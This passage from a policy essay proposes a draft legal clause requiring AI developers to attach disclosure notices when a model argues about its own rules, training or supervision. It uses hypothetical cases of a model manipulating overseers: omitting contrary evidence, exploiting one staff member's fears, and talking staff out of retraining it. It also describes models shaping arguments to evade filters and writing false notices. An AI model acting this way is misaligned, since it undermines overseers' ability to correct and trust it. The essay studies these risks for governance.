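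The Office of the Federal Register's *Administrative Procedure Act* sets a stricter rule for formal, trial-like hearings at US agencies. An interested outsider may not privately contact the decision-makers about the merits of the case. If one does, the official must put any written message, a memo of any spoken one, and any reply on the public record. The agency can then require the offending party to show why it shouldn't lose its claim as a result.

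This rule suits AI persuasion well because it doesn't rely on the speaker to be honest about its aims. Other people can read what the speaker said and judge for themselves. In version C, the model plays on one staff member's dread of seeming callous. If the three staff members compared their conversations, they would see that only one had received that appeal. The rule is also easy to apply to a chatbot, because the conversation is already in writing.

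It fits less well in other respects. A hearing usually has an opposing party with a reason to read the record and answer it, while the staff may have nobody whose job is to defend the old rule. The statute applies to outsiders, but the model works inside the company. And a ban on private contact would make no sense where staff have asked the model for its opinion.

Ordinary rule-making is a better comparison, and the law there is more relaxed. In *"Ex Parte" Communications in Informal Rulemaking* (2014), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, describes informal contacts with the public as important and valuable. ACUS considers a general ban undesirable because a ban would make a flexible process more adversarial, but it accepts narrower limits that protect the integrity of the decision. The Surface Transportation Board took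 this approach in *Ex Parte Communications in Informal Rulemaking Proceedings* (2018), which changed its rules to permit private contacts in informal rule-making as long as they are disclosed.

The law of agency comes closest to the relationship between a model and its developer. An agent acts on behalf of another party, the principal, and under their control, as an estate agent or a company's buyer does. LibreTexts' *Duties of Agents and Principals*, a business-law textbook, says that agents must tell their principal all material facts that affect the principal's interests. The California Civil Code's *Agent to use ordinary diligence to keep principal informed* requires only ordinary diligence in keeping the principal informed of the agent's acts.

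A human adviser who behaved like the model in version B would probably breach the textbook duty. If a buyer recommends a supplier and leaves out the facts that count against it, her employer doesn't have to prove significant harm or a false statement. Unlike lobbying law, agency law also covers speech within an organisation, and it requires people to volunteer information. But it has no one to hold to the duty when the adviser is a language model. An employer can sue a buyer for damages or dismiss her, and these remedies have little meaning for a model.

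### The developer or the AI system

One proposal would put legal duties on the AI system itself. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that the law should treat capable AI agents as "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights. They point out that the law already separates the two for young children, who have rights but few duties. They reply to the objection that an AI system is only a tool by saying that a tool can't reason about the law. If a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

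In addition to the duty on the system itself, developers or others who control an AI agent would have to ensure that it is designed to obey the law, even when its principal orders otherwise. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this to corporate law, under which a state grants a charter only for lawful purposes, and directors who deliberately make a company break the law violate their own duties to it. They doubt that punishment after the event would be enough for AI, because lawbreaking by a capable system may be hard to detect and its cause hard to prove.

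The proposal is attractive here because the developer in version B doesn't know how the model chose its facts, and a duty on the model would fall on the only party that might know. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) notes that O'Keefe and colleagues deliberately build on the traditional law of principals and agents, where a duty of candour would fit well.

Scholars who met in Cambridge in August 2025 to discuss the proposal raised several objections, which O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. Some feared that calling the AI a legal actor would deflect attention from the companies that build it. The 2025 article had already argued that the developer is responsible precisely because it created and directs a new kind of actor. Others thought that duties without rights wouldn't work, because a fair hearing on whether an AI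 system broke the law might require giving it counsel or an appeal. The workshop report concedes this point but maintains that such a system could still have far fewer rights than a person.

Participants also worried about automatic compliance. People tolerate many laws partly because officials enforce them with some discretion, and a system that obeyed every rule to the letter could give rarely enforced rules effects that legislators never intended. Under a disclosure duty, an overly cautious model could attach a notice to everything it wrote, and its overseers would stop reading the notices.

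Oversight raises a further difficulty, because the model in version C is deceiving its principal, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues mainly worry about obedient AI agents that break the law for their principals. They call these agents "AI henchmen" and most want to regulate those in government. A duty on the model helps only if training has made the model law-abiding, and whether training worked is one of the things overseers are trying to find out. There is also currently no disclosure law for a law-abiding model to follow.

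The developer is therefore better placed to bear the duty. It can pay a fine, keep records and change the model, and Article 50(1) already requires providers to design systems that identify themselves. The rule can keep the useful part of the law-following proposal by requiring the developer to build a model that discloses its aims without being asked, and to test whether it does.

### What should trigger a notice

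The choice of trigger determines how many notices people have to read. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer's staff have 2,000 exchanges a day with an internal model. In 1 in 100 exchanges, the model argues for changing its own rules or supervision, and 60% of its messages count as tailored to the reader.

| What triggers a notice | Notices a day | Reading time at 30 seconds each |
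| --- | --- | --- |
| Every exchange | 2,000 | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| Any tailored message | 1,200 | 10 hours |
| Any argument for changing the system's rules or supervision | 20 | 10 minutes |

A notice on every exchange would take the company about two working days of reading each day, and 99% of it would concern matters such as spreadsheet formulas. Tailoring is a poor trigger for a notice, even though it is a common means of manipulation, because a chatbot tailors nearly everything and most of this is what users want, such as a simpler explanation for a beginner. The 60% figure could easily be 95% or 5%, depending on how a court defined "tailoring".

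The narrowest trigger takes the least time to review, but it is slightly too narrow. It would miss a model that argues against a change, such as one that talks its overseers out of retraining it. It would also miss a model that makes no argument but writes an apparently neutral summary that leaves out the evidence on one side. If the rule also covers summaries that staff request for such a decision and defences of the existing rules, the number of items to read might rise from 20 to 60, which would still take only half an hour.

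Someone or something must then recognise these exchanges. Suppose the developer uses a software filter that catches 90% of the original 20 arguments and wrongly flags 5% of the other 1,980 exchanges. The filter would produce 18 correct notices and 99 mistaken ones every day, so about 85% would be wrong. It would also miss two arguments, and a model acting to avoid notices would try to make its arguments look like those two.

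A disclosure duty would be more reliable if it applied whenever a company considered changing a model's rules. Companies generally know when they are doing this, because somebody opens a document and invites comments. Anything the model contributes to that document would need a notice, whether or not a filter flags it as persuasive.

Before anyone proposes changing a rule, a model could convince an engineer over several weeks of coding that the rule is foolish, and she could then propose the change as her own idea. US agencies face a similar problem with contacts before they publish a proposed rule. The recommendation as printed in the Federal Register (2014) advises agencies not to restrict these early contacts, but says they may disclose them later, for instance in the preamble to the proposal. Similarly, when a proposal opens, a developer could search its logs for earlier conversations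 about the rule and disclose them. Staff wouldn't have to do anything until then, and nobody would have to predict which casual remarks will matter.

### What the notice should contain

Identity disclosure adds little for a trained overseer, but it's worth keeping because people paste arguments from chatbots into their own emails, and the colleagues who receive them may not know where they came from.

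The requirement to disclose the principal needs more adjustment, since the staff already know that the model works for their employer. It would be more useful to disclose whether any person instructed the model to support this outcome. The staff would want to know if a manager had told it to argue for a looser rule, and even more so if nobody had, because the model would then have arrived at its position in some other way.

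To disclose intent, the notice should state the outcome that the material supports, such as "This memo argues for removing the alert rule." The experiments described earlier suggest that naming a specific direction has more effect than a general warning about bias. If the material is meant to support no outcome, the notice should state that, and an auditor can later check the statement against the material.

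The means of persuasion are the hardest to disclose. A model may be unable to explain accurately how its internal calculations led to one sentence and not another, so a duty to explain "how the message was selected" would encourage plausible stories rather than accurate explanations. The law can require information that somebody can check. In the fictional case, the model would have to disclose any information about the reader that it used and, from the evidence it had against the outcome, the most important points it left out. The EU's political advertising rules make a similar compromise by not requiring disclosure of the complete workings of the targeting system.

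The word "important" matters in such a duty because, without it, a model that used six facts out of sixty could comply by listing the other fifty-four, which would hide the three that are important.

### Sanctions that fit a deceived developer

A fine is a poor remedy when a developer's own model has deceived it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a more useful remedy for this case, canceling the legal effect of what the AI system achieved. Under contract law, a person can usually cancel an agreement if they entered it in justified reliance on the other side's fraudulent or material misrepresentation. Courts can likewise set aside arbitrary decisions by US agencies.

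For oversight, the equivalent would be to suspend the staff's decision and make them decide again. They could reach the same answer, since the rule may be a bad one. This remedy directly addresses the staff's loss of a fair chance to judge and, unlike the EU's ban on manipulation, doesn't depend on whether the model was right about the rule.

Staff can restore a deleted sentence in a rulebook in seconds, but if the developer has already trained and released a successor model, undoing the change may require retraining or withdrawing that model. The review should therefore happen before the change takes effect. Fines would still be appropriate for a developer that never tested its model, kept no records or covered up a breach.

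### A draft clause

The clause below is the author's illustration. No legislature has proposed it, and a real one would need definitions and exceptions.

The rule would apply when an AI system supplies an argument, recommendation or summary for a decision on whether to change its own rules, training or supervision, or those of its successors. The developer would have to design and test the system so that this material begins by stating that an AI system produced it; which outcome it supports, or that it supports none; whether any person instructed the system to support that outcome; the most important contrary evidence that the system had and left out; and any information about the reader that the system used to shape it. These statements would not excuse a falsehood or an appeal that exploits a reader's personal weakness. The developer would have to keep the material and any related conversations,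 and make them available to everyone taking part in the decision, and to an independent evaluator, within two working days and before the decision takes effect. If the developer learned that a required statement was missing or false, or that the material contained a falsehood or exploitative appeal, it would have to suspend the decision until people had reviewed it without the system's help. The developer could not train the system on whether people accepted the material. A regulator could fine a developer that neglected these duties or concealed a breach, but not merely because its system disagreed with it.

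The two-day limit in paragraph 4 comes from an older rule in the Code of Federal Regulations for staff of the federal postal rate commission. An employee who received a private communication about a contested case had two working days to report who took part, what they said, the circumstances, and how it related to the case. Other parts of the clause also have models in existing law:

| Part of the rule | Choice in the draft clause | Nearest existing model |
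| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty holder | The developer, through design and testing | AI Act, Article 50(1) |
| Protected persons | People who decide on the system's rules or supervision | Officials covered by US lobbying law |
| Trigger | Material supplied for a particular decision | Private contacts on the merits of a US agency hearing |
| Content | Identity, outcome, instructions, contrary evidence and personal tailoring | An agent's duty to inform, and EU political advertising rules |
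| Timing | At the start of the material | Disclosure at the start of US telemarketing calls |
| Record | Shared with everyone who decides | US agencies' rules on private contacts |
| Sanction | A fresh decision, with fines for neglect | Voidable contracts and agency decisions that courts set aside |

**Version A** already nearly complies. The model discloses the outcome it seeks by telling the staff that it wants the rule changed. It would also have to add the contrary evidence it left out and say whether anybody had instructed it. If that rule requires successors to alert a human when a user talks about suicide, the memo might begin: "An AI system wrote this memo to argue for removing the alert rule. Nobody instructed it to do so. The memo leaves out evidence that some alerts led to timely help. It uses no information about you."

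Version B breaches the clause because the model hides how it selected its facts. Once somebody discovers this, the staff must make their decision again, even though every statement in the memo was true and no user has come to harm. The regulator can't fine the developer if the developer had tested the model properly and acted when it found out. If the model had instead attached a statement that it left out nothing important, that would be a specific lie, which an investigator can disprove more easily than a general impression of balance.

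**Version C** breaches paragraph 3 whatever the notice contains, because a model can't make a false claim acceptable by announcing that it wants to persuade people. The shared record also gives the staff a reasonable chance of catching the personal appeal if they read each other's conversations.

### A system that has no intent, or misreports it

Many laws depend on what somebody intended, but *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) observes that concepts such as intent can't be applied straightforwardly to AI systems. A developer could argue that it has nothing to disclose because its model has no aims.

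O'Keefe and colleagues reply in their 2025 article that courts can't see into people's minds either, and infer intent from behaviour and circumstances. For an AI system, the evidence could include its instructions, its training, its written reasoning and perhaps one day a direct examination of its internal workings. They also reply that a law can prohibit an act without requiring a particular mental state. Their example is a misleading statement made to obtain someone's property. They argue that the public should care more about whether an AI system makes such statements than about whether it is morally to blame.

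When polled about humans, the scholars at the workshop split evenly between treating a mental state as something the subject really experiences and treating it as whatever best explains the subject's behaviour. For AI systems, most preferred the second approach, although many remained sceptical about attributing mental states to them at all. The draft clause mostly avoids this dispute because it depends on which outcome the memo supports, and a careful reader can judge that from the text without deciding whether the model wanted anything.

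Misreporting is more serious, because a model with a reason to mislead its overseers has the same reason to falsify the notice. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and advise caution about treating a lack of guilty thoughts in that reasoning as proof of innocence. The developer therefore needs evidence other than the model's own account. It could have people, or a separate AI system, prepare the case for keeping the rule. If that case includes an important fact that the model had but left out of both its memo and its notice, the model omitted something it should have included. A separate system built from the same model might share its blind spots, so this check works best with people or a model from another developer.

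A false notice can still do harm in the meantime by making staff trust a memo they would otherwise have doubted. The developer should therefore present the notice as a claim by the model, not as a certificate.

### A notice that fails or backfires

A model might learn to exaggerate more once its notices had made readers sceptical, as some human advisers do after disclosing a conflict of interest. Paragraph 6 of the draft clause addresses this by keeping the staff's acceptance out of the training data. This protection is imperfect because developers train models on human approval in many other settings, and a model that learned to oversell to customers could do the same to overseers.

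A technique may also keep working after it is disclosed, which is a good reason not to rely on the notice alone. Most readers in the sponsored-book experiment kept their book even after the researchers explained everything, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels modelled on current e-commerce standards appear insufficient.

This is the reason for the record and the fresh review. At least one person who decides on the rule could read the contrary case and write down a provisional view before seeing the model's memo. If the memo then changes her mind, she can point to the argument that changed it. This takes one person an hour or two, which is little for a rule that will affect every user of the successor.

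### The effect on useful dissent

A model that has found a real flaw in its rules should be able to tell its overseers, and a burdensome disclosure duty could discourage this. The draft clause adds a few lines to the top of a memo. It doesn't limit the model's arguments or require permission beforehand.

The greater risk is how people react to those lines. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that participants who saw the intent notice supported stronger penalties against the campaign behind the chatbot, and acknowledge that this could burden institutions that have honest reasons to persuade. Staff who read "This memo argues for removing the alert rule" might similarly conclude that the model is misbehaving and have it retrained. If that happened often enough, training would teach the model to stop declaring its disagreements, though it might still disagree.

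Paragraph 7 protects the developer from a fine when its model disagrees, but no law can easily stop the developer from reacting badly. A company could adopt a policy of never treating a properly disclosed argument, by itself, as evidence of a fault. Staff would still have to investigate a model that argued every week for less supervision, but they would do so because of the pattern and would not punish the model for the honesty that revealed it.

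A narrow clause also avoids most of the free-speech problem that hampered California's broader bills, since it leaves the public's conversations with chatbots alone.

### Outside evaluators as recipients

A developer that writes the tests, keeps the records and decides when a notice was false is policing itself. It may want honest advice about its rules, but it also wants to release its next model on time.

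Paragraph 4 therefore sends the record to an independent evaluator as well as to the staff. An evaluation of 20 business days, the minimum that the EU's code of practice suggests for most cases, would cover less than a tenth of a year's advice. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with continuing access to its models and staff, could read a disputed memo on the day it arrives.

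Suppose an evaluator checks 250 of a year's notices at random and can always recognise a false one. If 1 notice in 100 is false, the chance of finding one is about 92%. If only 1 in 1,000 is false, the chance falls to about 22%. A random check would therefore probably miss a model that lied only when a decision mattered greatly. The evaluator should examine every notice attached to the most consequential decisions, such as whether successors must accept being shut down, and sample the rest.

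Evaluators are also open to persuasion. One who spends all year with a model may come to trust it as much as the staff do, and may also grow friendly with the company. Regulators could require companies to rotate evaluators, and the evaluator's employer could ask a colleague who never talks to the model to reread some of the files. An evaluator whom the developer can dismiss for an unwelcome finding adds little independence, so an authority or an industry fund could appoint and pay evaluators instead.

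The evaluator also needs the power to act on a false notice. Under the draft clause, only the developer can suspend a decision, and only after it learns of a breach. A stricter version would let the evaluator suspend a decision for a fixed period, say ten working days, while people review the question. This would give an outsider a limited veto over a company's internal rules, and developers would object that a mistaken evaluator could delay an urgent safety fix. An exception for changes that tighten supervision would meet most of that objection. However, a persuasive model could try to describe a loosening as a tightening, so the evaluator would have to decide whether a change qualified.
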